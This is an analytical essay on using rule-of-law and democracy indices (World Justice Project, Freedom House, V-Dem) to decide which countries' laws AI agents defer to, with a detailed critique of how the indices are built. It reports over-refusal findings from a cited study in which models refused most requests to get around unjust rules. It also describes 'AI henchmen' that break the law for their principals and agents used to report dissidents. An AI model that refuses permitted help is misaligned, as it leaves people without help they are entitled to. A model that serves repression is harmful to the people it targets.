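# Using Rule-of-Law and Democracy Indices to Decide Which Countries' Laws AI Agents Should Defer To

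## The proposal: using country scores to decide whose law an AI agent respects

AI agents carry out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf, such as sending messages, buying goods or filing documents. They work across borders, so their developers must decide how far an agent should respect each country's law, including law that serves repression. One option is to use the ratings that research institutes and advocacy groups publish on the quality of each country's courts and its political freedom. An agent would respect the law of a country that scores well and give no weight to law as such in a country that scores badly.

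Suppose an AI agent manages a newspaper's correspondence and files, and an official writes that local law requires the paper to hand over the name of a confidential source. In one country, a judge signed the demand after a hearing, the paper's lawyers can appeal, and judges sometimes rule against the government. In another, the statute has the same wording, but judges who rule against the government lose their posts, and the source will probably go to prison for what she told the paper. There is a good case for the agent to act differently in the two countries because their institutions differ, even though the text of the law is the same. A country score is an easy way to include a judgement about those institutions in the agent's decision.

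The newspaper is the principal, meaning the person or organisation whose instructions the agent carries out. The provider is the company that trains the underlying model and sets the rules of conduct for agents built on it. Deferring to a country's law means treating the law itself as a reason to comply, apart from the merits of what it requires or forbids. For example, an agent defers to law when it files a pointless form because a statute requires it, but not when it refuses to help with a poisoning because poison kills people.

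Deference also differs from obeying the law to avoid punishment. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) contrasts such obedience with what legal philosophers call the internal point of view, which means accepting law as a standard for conduct. An agent that held this view would comply even if it faced no punishment.

### The law-following argument and its premise

*Law-Following AI*, a 2025 Fordham Law Review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, argues at length for building deference to law into AI agents. It begins with loyal agents, which act for their principal's benefit and on their principal's instructions. Loyalty alone does not stop an agent from breaking the law when doing so would benefit the principal. The article calls such agents "AI henchmen". A henchman may appear law-abiding much of the time. The pre-publication text, which the Institute for Law & AI put online, compares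 it to a drug smuggler who scrupulously follows traffic rules because a speeding stop would expose the cargo.

So something besides loyalty has to restrain the agent. If the provider picks a set of ethical values to do this, people who do not share those values will object, with some justification. O'Keefe and colleagues point to the row over Google's Gemini in early 2024, when its image generator drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse and critics accused AI companies of building their employees' politics into their products. They prefer to use law as a side-constraint, meaning that the agent pursues its principal's aims but refuses to use unlawful means.

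O'Keefe and colleagues give two kinds of reason for preferring law, and the rest of the argument over indices depends on distinguishing them. The first is that law has "in a republic" the greatest legitimacy of any single source of values. The second is procedural. Lawyers broadly agree on where to find the law, legal rules tend to be clearer than ethical maxims, and courts, which have no equivalent in ethics, exist to settle disputes about what the rules mean.

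O'Keefe and colleagues claim less than their title suggests. They do not want agents to obey every law, and they accept that an agent should sometimes run a legal risk. They also think some disobedience is probably necessary for legal systems to develop. They are most confident about agents that do government work, and are uncertain what the law should require of private companies before an agent goes into use.

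The argument depends heavily on the words "in a republic." To support them, the article cites the United States Constitution's checks and balances, judicial review, independent judiciary, and a legislature whose chambers answer to different electorates, so that a new law needs wide agreement. A country can lack any of these features. Where a ruling party writes the statutes and appoints compliant judges, the argument gives no reason to prefer the statute to the provider's own values.

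Other statements of the idea have the same setting. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, bases the duty to restrain government agents on "the Anglo-American political tradition and our constitutional design". The restatement by O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, bases the claim of legitimacy on "democratically enacted laws".

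The pre-publication text ends with thirteen open questions, one of which is how to keep authoritarian governments from using law-following agents for repression. It warns that an agent that rigorously follows an autocracy's laws could stop people from resisting the government, or could be used for compulsory surveillance and to report dissidents. Law-following would then promote "rule by law", in which rulers use statutes as an instrument without submitting to them. The published article's research agenda has ten questions and omits this one. It is also not a main theme of the 2026 proceedings, which cover topics including liability, legal reasoning, over-strict enforcement and autonomous weapons.

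In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey ways of using law to guide AI systems and discuss how those systems should treat unjust laws. They are unequivocal that a well-aligned system will not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They find less extreme cases harder, such as a tax law that mainly burdens a minority too weak to contest it democratically. They warn that a system that picks which laws to follow could undermine the equal application of law and eventually erode the rule of law. One possible solution they suggest is to align AI systems with the human rights in international law, even where domestic law violates them.

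Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, doubts the premise even for democracies, because laws lag behind social change, can carry the biases of dominant groups, and conflict between countries. She adds that an agent needs moral and social judgement to follow the spirit of a law, which brings back the disputes over values that law was supposed to avoid. These are fair objections to treating any country's law as an accurate record of what its people want, but they are weaker objections to the claim that an elected legislature has more right to set limits than a software company does.

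### Two meanings of the rule of law

If legitimacy depends on institutions, a provider needs to know which institutions matter, and legal theory offers a narrower and a wider answer.

On the thin conception, the rule of law means general, public and predictable rules that independent courts apply. Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, listed eight requirements in *The Morality of Law* (1964), among them that rules be public, clear, stable, possible to obey and not retroactive, and that officials follow them. In 1977, Joseph Raz added independent and accessible courts, and concluded that an undemocratic state that denies human rights could, in principle, satisfy the rule of law better than Western democracies do. He saw the rule of law as one of several virtues of a legal system, and no guarantee of justice. Fuller was more hopeful, and thought that tyrannies tend to fail even the formal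 tests because they come to need secret decrees and retroactive statutes.

The thick conception adds fundamental rights and accountable government. Tom Bingham, a senior British judge, defended a version that includes the protection of human rights. In his view, a state that savagely persecutes part of its people does not observe the rule of law, even if it carefully enacts the statutes under which it persecutes them.

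The newspaper could instead be in a third country, where honest, competent judges apply the statute exactly as written but no election could ever have changed it. The demand for the source's name would then have a claim to deference on the thin conception, but little or none on the thick one. The procedural reasons in the law-following argument (clear sources, working courts) hold in this country, but the democratic reasons do not. Someone who picks an index therefore takes a side, knowingly or not, on which set of reasons counts.

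### What a score would decide

A provider could use a country's score to decide whether to offer its service there, whether the company itself should obey when the state orders it to hand over records or block a topic, or whether its agent should give weight to local law.

A company can make these decisions separately. It might sell its agent in a country with poor courts, obey a valid order there for a customer's billing records, and still train the agent to give no weight to a statute against insulting the president. A single country score suits the decision on access fairly well, because the company either offers the agent in a country or doesn't. It suits decisions about the agent's conduct less well, because the agent deals with particular laws, and a repressive state also has traffic rules, building codes and a law against theft. An agent that deferred to none of these laws would still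 avoid theft on the merits, but it would lose the reason to follow ordinary rules that are valuable because everyone follows the same ones.

A low score also doesn't change anyone's legal duties. A provider with staff and assets in a country must answer to its courts however a foreign institute rates them, and so must the newspaper. If the agent withholds the source's name because the country scored below a threshold, the editor may go to jail. So a score can help answer the moral question of whether a law deserves respect, but not the legal question of who has to comply.

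Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, a paper for a workshop on AI and plural values, distinguish laws that require omission from laws that require false statements. When a law requires omission, as the European "right to be forgotten" does by obliging search engines to delist results, they expect companies to comply, and they recommend reading the law as narrowly as legally possible and disclosing what it has removed. When a law compels the system to assert something false, the developer cannot comply honestly and must either obey or leave the market; they note that companies have done both. This distinction depends on what the law demands, so it would apply in the same way in a country with an excellent score.

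Deference has degrees as well. At the low end, the agent only avoids breaking the law itself. A more deferential agent also refuses to help its principal break the law, or even to explain how someone might get around it. A still more deferential one also does what the law requires of it, such as keeping logs or handing over a file. At the far end, the agent helps enforce the law on its own initiative. A reader of *Law-Following AI 3*, one of the forum posts in which O'Keefe first set out the idea, had this far end in mind when he objected that such a system in the 1940s would have turned in any Jews it found to the Nazis, because that was the lawful thing to do.

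An agent that only avoids breaking the law may still have to do what a state orders, because statutes impose duties as well as prohibitions. If a state makes it an offence not to report dissidents, the agent has to report them. The demand on the newspaper is of the same type, since the agent would break the law by declining. Most defenders of law-following AI would say they are asking only for this low level of deference, but a provider that wants mild deference everywhere cannot get it by instructing agents to break no laws. It would have to exempt duties to disclose and report, or require a higher country score before its agents comply with them.

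Strict compliance also raises a problem that the 2026 proceedings discuss in general terms. An agent that always complies resembles perfect enforcement, which people resent even for traffic laws they approve of. Rules that officials rarely apply would suddenly restrict what people can do. In a repressive state, lax enforcement may be the source of most of the freedom people have, so the same agent could do more harm there than the written laws alone would suggest.

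Current models already lean towards compliance with rules. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested whether language models would help people get around rules that didn't deserve obedience because they were unjust, came from an illegitimate authority or called for an exception. Over 19,430 evaluations, the models gave usable advice 24.6% of the time, against 4.2% for control cases. The figure rose to 32.9% when the body behind the rule had no standing to make it. Even among requests that posed no separate safety concern, the models refused 59.6%. This is an imperfect measure of deference to law, because rules include more than statutes and a refusal can come from general caution as easily as from respect for authority. Still, the results suggest that a provider that does nothing will have an agent that mostly refuses to help people get around bad rules, with only a modest allowance for who made them,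 rather than a neutral one.

### The case for an outside score

The best argument for using indices follows from the argument for having AI agents follow the law. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to company values because AI developers are, in a phrase they borrow, a "very narrow slice of the global population". But if law deserves deference only where institutions are sound, someone has to decide which countries qualify. If the provider decides country by country, the same narrow group ends up judging governments. Using an index leaves that judgement to an outside organisation that compiled its ratings for other purposes and doesn't sell AI agents.

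Commercial pressure strengthens the case for a fixed rule. A provider with a large contract in a country has a strong incentive to find its courts acceptable, and a provider in a dispute with a government has the opposite incentive. Under a fixed rule, either would have to make any exception publicly. The main indices come out yearly with published methods, so a newspaper choosing an agent could look up how it will treat local law, and a government that dislikes the result could see what it would have to change. Such a rule has some of the virtues Fuller wanted in law because it is general, public and known in advance.

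Using country scores also partly addresses Kolt and colleagues' concern about systems that pick and choose among laws. Under a threshold rule, an agent defers to the law of every country above a chosen score and no others, so the choice is made once, in advance, for whole legal systems. Kolt and colleagues suggest using international human rights law to assess the content of each law. This allows finer distinctions, but someone must interpret broad treaty language for every statute and every request. In practice, the model would often have to do this in the middle of a task, while a user argues that the government is illegitimate and its law therefore void. Any user can make that argument about any government, but however persuasive it is, it doesn't change a score the model looks up.

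A provider also cannot avoid the problem by refusing to sort countries. If agents deferred equally to every country's law, they would serve the worst governments, and if they deferred to none, they would give up law-following even where the argument for it is most convincing. But the case for an outside score assumes that the score measures what makes a country's law worth deferring to, a property researchers call validity. A rating can lack validity even if it is public, regular and independent.

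### Proposals so far, and three sample rules

No known published proposal ties an AI agent's deference to a named index with a stated cut-off, and no provider is known to use such a test. Either may still exist, since the literature is only a few years old and, as Kolt and colleagues observe, the details of law's role in the design of widely used systems are not public.

Kazeev and Phan come closest to this proposal. They want lawfulness to be part of a fixed minimum standard for the conduct of AI systems. They argue that it can be judged by an external standard, because one can assess how predictably and impersonally a country applies its rules against "institutional benchmarks of rule predictability", whatever a particular statute says. This is the thin conception of the rule of law, with a way to measure it. But they name no index and set no threshold, and they use the benchmarks to show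 that lawfulness is more than local opinion, not to sort countries into those whose law counts and those whose law does not. They want AI systems in every country not to fabricate evidence, help with bribes or evade legitimate adjudication, and they stress this most for places where bribery is normal.

Two other projects are related to this proposal. *AI Amplified Democratic Backsliding* describes a country index of the danger that AI poses to democracy. The index includes ordinary democracy indicators so that authoritarian states score worse at a given level of AI capability. It therefore uses democracy scores in AI policy, but to measure risk rather than to instruct agents. *The Dictatorship Eval* tests how models respond to authoritarian requests, focusing on the act requested, wherever the request comes from. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses other methods. It includes questions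 about legitimate power in its guidance to the models and limits its service by region.

Nobody has written down an index test, so the three threshold rules below were made up for illustration. No company or institute has endorsed them. They draw on the World Justice Project, an American organisation that scores countries on the rule of law; Freedom House, an American advocacy group that rates political rights and civil liberties; and V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden that classifies political regimes.

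| Rule | The agent defers to local law where | Origin of the line |
|---|---|---|
| W | the World Justice Project gives the country at least 0.50 | midpoint of a scale from 0 to 1 |
| F | Freedom House gives the country the status "Free" | highest of three statuses |
| V | V-Dem classes the country as a "liberal democracy" | highest of four classes |

The cutoffs are arbitrary. Under Rule W, a country at 0.49 and a country at 0.51 get opposite treatment, although people who appear in their courts may notice no difference. Rules F and V borrow boundaries that the index makers drew to describe countries, not to decide when software should obey their laws. Rule V could as easily include V-Dem's "electoral democracies", which hold free multiparty elections but have weaker courts, legislative checks or civil liberties, and this would lengthen the list of countries.

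Applying each rule also requires knowing which country to look up, and that is often unclear. Kolt and colleagues list the countries where the system operates, where its servers are, where the developer, deployer or user is based, and where the system's action affects people. The newspaper may publish in one country from servers in another, while its source lives in a third, whose police want the source's name. Some of those countries may score above the cutoff and others below it.

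## The World Justice Project Rule of Law Index

The World Justice Project began with six countries in 2008. Its Rule of Law Index now covers 143 countries and jurisdictions, home to about 90% of the world's people, and scores each one yearly from 0 to 1. Rule W uses a cutoff of 0.50.

The World Justice Project calls its approach "thick", and its questions concern how officials actually behave, regardless of the constitution's text. This suits the newspaper's problem, which depends more on what judges can safely do than on the statute's wording.

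### From one answer to a country's score

The project divides the rule of law into eight factors and 44 sub-factors, and measures them with more than 550 variables. Most of the variables come from questionnaires that local lawyers and academics fill in. The rest come from polls of the public and outside sources, such as data on civil conflict.

| Factor | What it covers | Experts | Public | Outside data |
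|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints on government powers | whether courts, legislature, auditors and press can check the government | 67% | 31% | 2% |
| Absence of corruption | bribery and misuse of office | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Open government | access to information, civic participation | 58% | 30% | 13% |
| Fundamental rights | equal treatment, fair trial, speech, religion, assembly, privacy, labour rights | 76% | 23% | 2% |
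| Order and security | crime, civil conflict, private violence | 11% | 34% | 54% |
| Regulatory enforcement | whether agencies apply rules properly and without bribes | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| Civil justice | access, delay, fairness and enforcement in civil courts | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| Criminal justice | investigation, trials, prisons, political interference | 77% | 23% | 0% |

To illustrate the averaging, suppose six lawyers answer a question about how likely it is that a journalist can criticise the government without punishment. They choose among four answers, coded 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0 from best to worst. One lawyer picks the best answer, two the second, two the third and one the worst, so the average score is 0.50.

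This question belongs to the sub-factor on freedom of expression. If the only other question in that sub-factor comes from the public poll and averages 0.70, the sub-factor scores 0.60. Fundamental rights has eight sub-factors, and if the other seven average 0.50, the factor scores 0.51. If the other seven factors average 0.55, the country's overall score is 0.545, which the project would publish as 0.55.

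If the government starts jailing its critics and all six lawyers switch to the worst answer, the sub-factor drops to 0.35 and the factor to 0.48. The overall score drops by only 0.004, to 0.541, even though the newspaper's source could now go to prison.

The effect is small because each sub-factor of fundamental rights makes up one eighth of one eighth, or 1/64, of the overall score. Press freedom also counts towards one of the six sub-factors of constraints on government powers, so a real crackdown would lower the score further. But if both sub-factors fell from a perfect 1 to 0 and nothing else changed, the overall score would fall by less than 0.04.

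The example leaves out a step in which the project rescales the variables before combining them. It uses the min-max method, with 2015 as the base year. In its standard form, this method sets the lowest observed value to 0 and the highest to 1. A score of 0.50 therefore means roughly that a country lies midway between the worst and best results of the base year, not that half of its judges are independent. So even the midpoint in Rule W, which seems natural, depends on which countries the project scored in 2015.

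### Who answers, and when

The public poll has 340 questions, 213 about people's own experiences, such as paying bribes or settling disputes, and 127 about their perceptions. A polling company normally asks a random sample of 1,000 people in each country. According to the World Justice Project's *Methodology* (2025), the 2025 edition drew on more than 215,000 households. The project used to poll only the three largest cities in each country. By 2025 it had national samples for 115 of the 143 countries and city samples for the other 28. Its Chinese sample was 508 people in Shanghai, Beijing and Guangzhou.

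Polls are expensive, so the project repeats them only every few years. Some countries' scores combine two polls, and of the 182 polls behind the 2025 edition, 113 dated from 2019 or earlier. Afghanistan's was from 2019, two years before the Taliban took power. Belarus's were from 2014 and 2017, before the mass arrests that followed its 2020 election. Afghanistan still ranked 142nd in 2025 because experts answer every year and their answers carry more weight. But old polls reflect earlier conditions, so they raise the scores of governments that have recently become repressive and lower the scores of those that have recently reformed.

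Experts completed about 4,100 questionnaires for the 2025 edition, an average of 29 per country. Rzeczpospolita's *Polska liderem odnowy. Wskaźnik Praworządności WJP 2026* (2026), a Polish newspaper report on the 2026 edition, gives a figure of 3,400 experts, or about 24 per country. The experts are split among four questionnaires, on civil and commercial law, constitutional and criminal law, labour law, and public health. If the split is even, only six or seven people per country answer the questions about civil liberties and criminal trials.

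The project excludes judges, prosecutors and other officials from this group. It offers the questionnaires in seven languages, including Russian and Thai but not Chinese, Hindi or Turkish, so in many countries its experts are people comfortable working in a foreign language. It also reminds returning experts of their answers from the year before, which reduces random variation but may also make scores slower to reflect real changes. Because the experts answer between February and June, a coup in July would not affect a country's score until the edition published in the autumn of the following year.

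About fifty members of the United Nations have no score. The reasons the project gives include government restrictions on polling, danger to interviewers, cost, and a shortage of practising lawyers. In recent years, which countries it adds has depended entirely on grants that pay for particular ones. A provider that used Rule W would need a default for countries without a score, but no single default would suit both Switzerland and North Korea, which were missing from the 2025 edition.

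### The 2026 edition

The project released its latest scores on 21 October 2026. Denmark came first, followed by Norway, Finland and Sweden. Venezuela came last, just below Afghanistan and Haiti. Scores fell in 62% of countries. The share was 68% in 2025 and 57% in 2024, according to the World Justice Project's *Global Rule of Law Recession Accelerates as Authoritarian Trend Deepens* (2025). Säfvelin (2026) reports in *Auktoritarism är inte längre en trend* that the decline has slowed but authoritarian rule is now entrenched.

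Mexico's score fell 2.7% to 0.39, the fourth-largest fall, and its rank dropped from 121st to 125th (Castillo, 2026, *México es el cuarto país con la mayor caída*). Libertad Digital's *El 62 % de países del mundo sufre un deterioro* (2026) lists the United States, Spain, Russia and China among the countries that declined. Poland's score rose by just under 1%, placing it 32nd, and its 4.22% gain since 2023 was the largest three-year improvement of any country. In the previous edition, the World Justice Project (2025) recorded the steepest falls in Russia (4.9%), Sudan (4.4%) and Mozambique (3.9%), and the largest rise in the Dominican Republic (2.1%).

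Sub-factor results are more relevant to whether an agent should respect a country's law. Rzeczpospolita reports that the ability of courts to limit the government weakened in 63% of countries. Freedom of expression declined in 64%, and freedom of assembly and association in 67%. Interference by the executive weakened civil justice in 64% of countries and criminal justice in 58%. Access to civil courts improved in about half. In the overall score, cheaper or more convenient courts can offset less independent judges.

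### Countries close to the line

Many countries score near 0.50. The 2025 average was 0.55 for the world and 0.51 for Latin America and the Caribbean, according to unomasuno's *México, entre los países peor evaluados en Estado de Derecho*. In the 2024 edition, Thailand, India and Brazil ranked 78th to 80th, with scores of about 0.50. Scores rarely change much in a year (Mexico's fell by only about 0.01 in 2026), so all three are probably still close to 0.50. Hungary is probably close to 0.50 too, since it ranked 78th in 2026. It had the lowest score among the countries of the European Union, the European Free Trade Association and North America.

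Very small differences in score decide whether these countries pass Rule W. The project rounds scores to two decimal places, so a country at 0.496 appears as 0.50 and passes, while a country at 0.494 appears as 0.49 and fails. In the example above, six lawyers moved the overall score by twice that gap when they changed their answers to a single question. Whether AI agents defer to the laws of India, a country of more than 1.4 billion people, could therefore depend on a handful of questionnaires.

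The project tests whether yearly changes in the factor scores could be due to chance. It pools the respondents from both years, draws 100 random samples from the pool and calculates how much the results vary from sample to sample. It then marks changes that are significant at the 10% level. With 143 countries and eight factors, this makes 1,144 tests a year, and about 114 of them would show a significant change even if nothing had changed. The test accounts only for chance differences in who answered. It can't detect an outdated poll or a reluctance to criticise the government that all respondents share.

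A provider could reduce these accidental changes by using two lines instead of one. For example, a country might gain deference when it rises above 0.53 and lose it only when it falls below 0.47. This would stop countries from switching back and forth each October, but two countries with the same score could get different treatment because of their past scores.

### What the average hides

Equal weighting is a bigger problem than noise. This table shows two invented countries, an efficient autocracy (Country A) and a disorderly democracy (Country B).

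| Factor | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints on government powers | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Absence of corruption | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Open government | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Fundamental rights | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Order and security | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Regulatory enforcement | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Civil justice | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Criminal justice | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| **Average of all eight** | **0.53** | **0.48** |
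| **Average of constraints, rights and criminal justice** | **0.37** | **0.51** |

Under Rule W, the agent defers to Country A's law but not Country B's. If the rule used only the three factors that matter most to the newspaper's source, the agent would defer to Country B's law instead.

Country A's order and security score lifts it above the threshold. Without that factor, its average would be 0.48. Safety from crime and civil war is valuable, and courts can't do much without it, but a police state may be very good at providing it. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of efficient regulators and honest tax offices. Singapore, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates all pass Rule W without being full democracies.

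Mexico, by contrast, scores just above Uganda, Mali and Iran, although Mexican voters elect the legislature that writes their laws. *México cae al lugar 125 de 143 países del mundo* (Trujillo Pérez, 2026) reports declines in nearly all of the index's eight factors. Mexico's low score is a good reason to doubt that its courts and police apply the law reliably, but it does little to justify treating an ordinary Mexican statute as having no more authority than a decree.

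Even a country with excellent institutions can also rank quite differently from one factor to another. LawFuel's *New Zealand Slips in Global Rule of Law Rankings* (2026), an analysis on a legal news site, shows New Zealand seventh overall, with a score of 0.83. The country ranked 4th on constraints on government powers, 11th on fundamental rights (down two places over the year) and 19th on order and security (up three). These differences and changes don't matter for Rule W at a score of 0.83, but similar changes could decide the outcome for a country at 0.50.

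Equal weighting probably also favours rich countries. Poland ranks 32nd both in the world and among the index's 51 high-income countries, so every country above it is high-income. Quick trials, decent prisons and thorough inspections cost money. A poor democracy with honest judges may score badly because it has too few judges.

The World Justice Project weights all factors equally because, it argues, people define the rule of law differently. This is reasonable for a general description of legal systems. But a provider that used the score for Rule W would be assuming that a gain in regulatory efficiency makes up for an equal loss of fundamental rights, which is much less plausible.

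### Answers given in fear

People who think the police might read their survey answers have a reason to praise the courts. The project says its polling partners use interviewing techniques that put people at ease, that respondents may decline to answer, and that in very rare cases it rewords or drops a question. It also lets experts keep their names out of its publications. But letting people decline doesn't remove the bias, because the average goes up if critics stay silent while supporters answer.

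The effect would be worst on the factors that matter most here. Outside data make up 54% of order and security, but only about 2% of constraints on government powers, 2% of fundamental rights and none of criminal justice. Almost all the data for the last three come from people who live under the government in question. If fear raised every answer from the public by 0.20, the fundamental rights score would rise by about 0.05. If it raised the experts' answers by the same amount too, the score would rise by almost 0.20, enough to put many repressive states above 0.50.

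Venezuela, Nicaragua and Cambodia were all among the bottom five in 2025, so enough people there were clearly willing to report bad conditions despite any fear of doing so. The project also leaves out officials, who have the most reason to flatter the government. The risk of distorted scores is greater in countries where control is less overt and lawyers have learned which subjects to avoid without being threatened.

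### What outside checks have found

In 2022 Matija Kovacic and Giulio Caperna, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, published a statistical audit of the 2021 index. They called the index a reliable tool with good statistical coherence and a robust structure. The project invites these audits, but the Centre is a public body with expertise in composite indices, and its finding is good evidence that the scores aren't just a product of how they are calculated. Coherence means that the parts of the index tend to rise and fall together. They do in most countries, so averaging them does little harm there. The difficult cases for an AI agent are countries that combine good courts or safe streets with weak rights, and a high average correlation doesn't resolve those.

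The project also compares its results with more than 90 outside sources, including Freedom House and V-Dem, and staff look for errors where the figures differ. As a result, agreement between the three indices is not entirely independent confirmation.

*Measuring the Rule of Law* (2017), by the law professors Mila Versteeg and Tom Ginsburg, compared the World Justice Project index with other leading indicators and found that the scores were highly correlated even though their definitions differed. The rule of law may be robust enough to show up under any definition. Or experts everywhere may be reporting a general impression of how well a country is run, in which case asking them separate questions about rights and regulation would add less information than the index's eight factors suggest.

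The political scientists Jørgen Møller and Svend-Erik Skaaning were less reassuring about an earlier set of measures, concluding in *On the Limited Interchangeability of Rule of Law Measures* (2011) that researchers could not freely substitute one for another. The same year, Ginsburg's *Pitfalls of Measuring the Rule of Law* warned that such a complex idea is hard to quantify.

Even highly correlated indices are not fully interchangeable under a threshold rule, because they can put the same country on opposite sides of the cutoff. Suppose that two indices follow a bell curve, correlate at 0.9, and each have a cutoff at the middle of their range. About 14% of countries would pass one and fail the other (the angle whose cosine is 0.9, divided by 180 degrees). Among 143 countries, the treatment of roughly 20 would depend on which index the provider chose. At a correlation of 0.95, there would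 still be about 14. Researchers who study worldwide trends can tolerate this much disagreement, but it is a serious problem for people who live in one of those countries.

The project's *Methodology* recommends using the index alongside other evidence and warns that data taken out of context can lead to "unintended or erroneous policy decisions". A provider could follow this advice by treating a low score as a reason to examine the country more closely, but it would lose some of the protection against commercial pressure that a fixed rule provides.

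### A narrower score

Since the project publishes its factor scores, a provider could ignore the overall score and average the scores for constraints on government powers, fundamental rights and criminal justice. The first two indicate whether anyone can stop a government that abuses a law and what its laws may do to people. Criminal justice matters because handing over a name may lead to a prosecution. This average would treat Countries A and B more sensibly than Rule W does.

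The criminal justice factor would still be imprecise, because it combines how well the police solve crimes and how quickly courts try them with whether politicians interfere in the verdict. A country whose police are efficient but whose judges obey the government could therefore get a middling score. For the newspaper, the most relevant sub-factors would be judicial limits on government, freedom of expression, fair trial and political interference in the courts.

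But narrower measures rest on fewer answers. If individual answers typically differ from the average by 0.3, the average of 1,000 members of the public has a standard error of about 0.01, while the average of six experts has one of about 0.12. Combining several questions helps less than it would if different experts answered each one, because an unusually gloomy or cautious group of six will affect every answer. A provider would have to choose between a stable number that mixes in crime rates and regulatory efficiency, and a more relevant one that could change considerably if a few experts dropped out.

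Even a well-chosen set of sub-factors would barely measure whether citizens had any part in making the law. The index covers elections mainly through one sub-factor, the lawful transfer of power, which is one of six under constraints on government powers and makes up 1/48, or about 2%, of the overall score. Someone who thinks law deserves deference because voters can change it would need an index that gives elections much more weight.

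## Freedom House's Freedom in the World ratings

Freedom in the World, which Freedom House has published every year since the 1970s, gives far more weight to elections and political competition. The 2026 edition came out in March and describes conditions in 2025. It covers 195 countries, including Switzerland and North Korea, so a provider that adopted Rule F (defer only to the laws of countries rated "Free") wouldn't need a default for missing countries.

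### From 25 answers to one of three labels

Analysts score each country on 25 questions, giving 0 to 4 points per question. Ten questions concern political rights, worth up to 40 points. They cover elections (three questions), party competition and participation (four), and whether elected officials actually govern, and do so openly and without corruption (three). The other fifteen concern civil liberties, worth up to 60 points. They cover expression and belief (four), assembly and association (three), the rule of law (four), and personal autonomy, which includes property and freedom of movement (four). Analysts can also subtract up to 4 points from the political rights score if a government is deliberately changing a territory's ethnic composition (Freedom House, 2026).

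Freedom House determines a country's status by converting each of the two scores into a rating from 1 (best) to 7 and averaging the ratings. An average of 2.5 or lower makes a country Free, 3.0 to 5.0 makes it Partly Free, and 5.5 or higher makes it Not Free. Newspapers usually report the total out of 100, which doesn't decide the status. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2016* (2016) gives the bands below. The organisation stopped presenting the ratings as a separate result in 2020, but it still uses the same formula.

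| Rating | Political rights score | Civil liberties score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36–40 | 53–60 |
| 2 | 30–35 | 44–52 |
| 3 | 24–29 | 35–43 |
| 4 | 18–23 | 26–34 |
| 5 | 12–17 | 17–25 |
| 6 | 6–11 | 8–16 |
| 7 | 0–5 | 0–7 |

In 2025 Albania had 28 points for political rights and 40 for civil liberties, according to Surf Wiki, which republishes Wikipedia's table of the ratings. Both scores earn a rating of 3, so the average is 3.0 and Albania is Partly Free. If the reviewers raised just two political rights answers by one point each, that score would reach 30, its rating would become 2, the average would fall to 2.5, and Albania would be Free. Two more points for civil liberties would leave that rating at 3, because a rating of 2 requires 44 points.

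The bands can also give a country a better status than one with a higher total score. A country with 30 points for political rights and 35 for civil liberties is Free with a total of 65, while a country with 29 and 43 is Partly Free with a total of 72.

The political rights and civil liberties ratings count equally toward a country's status, but political rights has fewer questions, so each of its questions carries about 5% of the weight and each civil liberties question about 3%. The three questions on elections together carry about 15%, compared with roughly 2% for the lawful transfer of power in the World Justice Project's index.

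### How much of the rating concerns courts

The four questions on the rule of law cover judicial independence, due process, protection from unlawful force and war, and equal treatment of different groups under the law. Only the first two are mainly about courts and prosecutors. The four together make up 16 of the 100 points and about 13% of the weight in a country's status.

A country with zero on all four rule-of-law questions and full marks everywhere else would have 40 points for political rights and 44 for civil liberties, giving it ratings of 1 and 2 and a status of Free. No real country has this pattern of scores, because a government that controls the judges usually damages the press and the elections too. But a country with fair elections, lively newspapers and judges who take bribes could easily pass Rule F. The status is a good indicator of whether voters had a part in making the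 law, but a much weaker one of whether a court will apply it honestly.

Under its question on free media, Freedom House tells analysts to consider whether journalists face pressure or surveillance aimed at identifying their sources. This prompt exactly fits the case of the newspaper and its confidential source, but it is one of twelve under a question worth 4 points.

A provider could use the scores for individual questions, which Freedom House has made available for every edition since 2013. It might require at least 3 points each for independent judges, due process and free media. This would fit the newspaper's case much better than the status does. But a single point is a quarter of the scale, and the provider would be relying on distinctions between a 2 and a 3 that the reviewers may have found hard to make.

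### Who decides the scores

For the 2026 edition, 134 analysts drafted the scores and country reports, and 28 advisers helped review them. The previous edition had 132 analysts and around 40 advisers, according to Freedom House's *Freedom in the World Research Methodology* (2025). The analysts use news reports, academic work, reports from campaign groups, personal contacts and some research on the ground. They defend their proposed scores at regional meetings with staff and advisers, who try to reach a consensus, but the staff make the final decision.

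Freedom House settles its scores by consensus, whereas the World Justice Project averages answers that people give separately. Separate answers show how far respondents disagree, but a consensus score doesn't. Freedom House also publishes no margin of error, so an outsider can't tell whether Albania's 28 was an easy decision or a compromise between 26 and 30. Discussion helps correct an analyst who has misread a statute or is harsher than colleagues who cover similar countries, but it can't correct a view that everyone at the meeting shares.

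Analysts start from the previous year's score and normally change it only if something happened during the year to justify the change. This keeps scores from drifting at random, but an old mistake can survive for years, and a slow decline with no striking event may take a long time to show.

### The 2026 results

In 2025, scores fell in 54 countries and rose in 35, the twentieth year in a row in which declines outnumbered gains. Finland scored 100, Sweden, Norway and New Zealand scored 99, and South Sudan scored 0. Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) lists 88 countries as Free, home to 21% of the world's people, down from 46% two decades earlier. India's change of status accounts for most of that fall, since more than a sixth of the world's people live there.

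Three countries rose from Partly Free to Free in Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026): Bolivia, which gained 4 points, and Fiji and Malawi, which gained 3 each. The report explains that Bolivia held successful elections that led to a peaceful transfer of power to the opposition. In Malawi, the incumbent president accepted defeat. Fiji had spent several years repairing the damage from a 2006 coup, with a change of government after the 2022 elections, looser restrictions on civil liberties and more independent courts.

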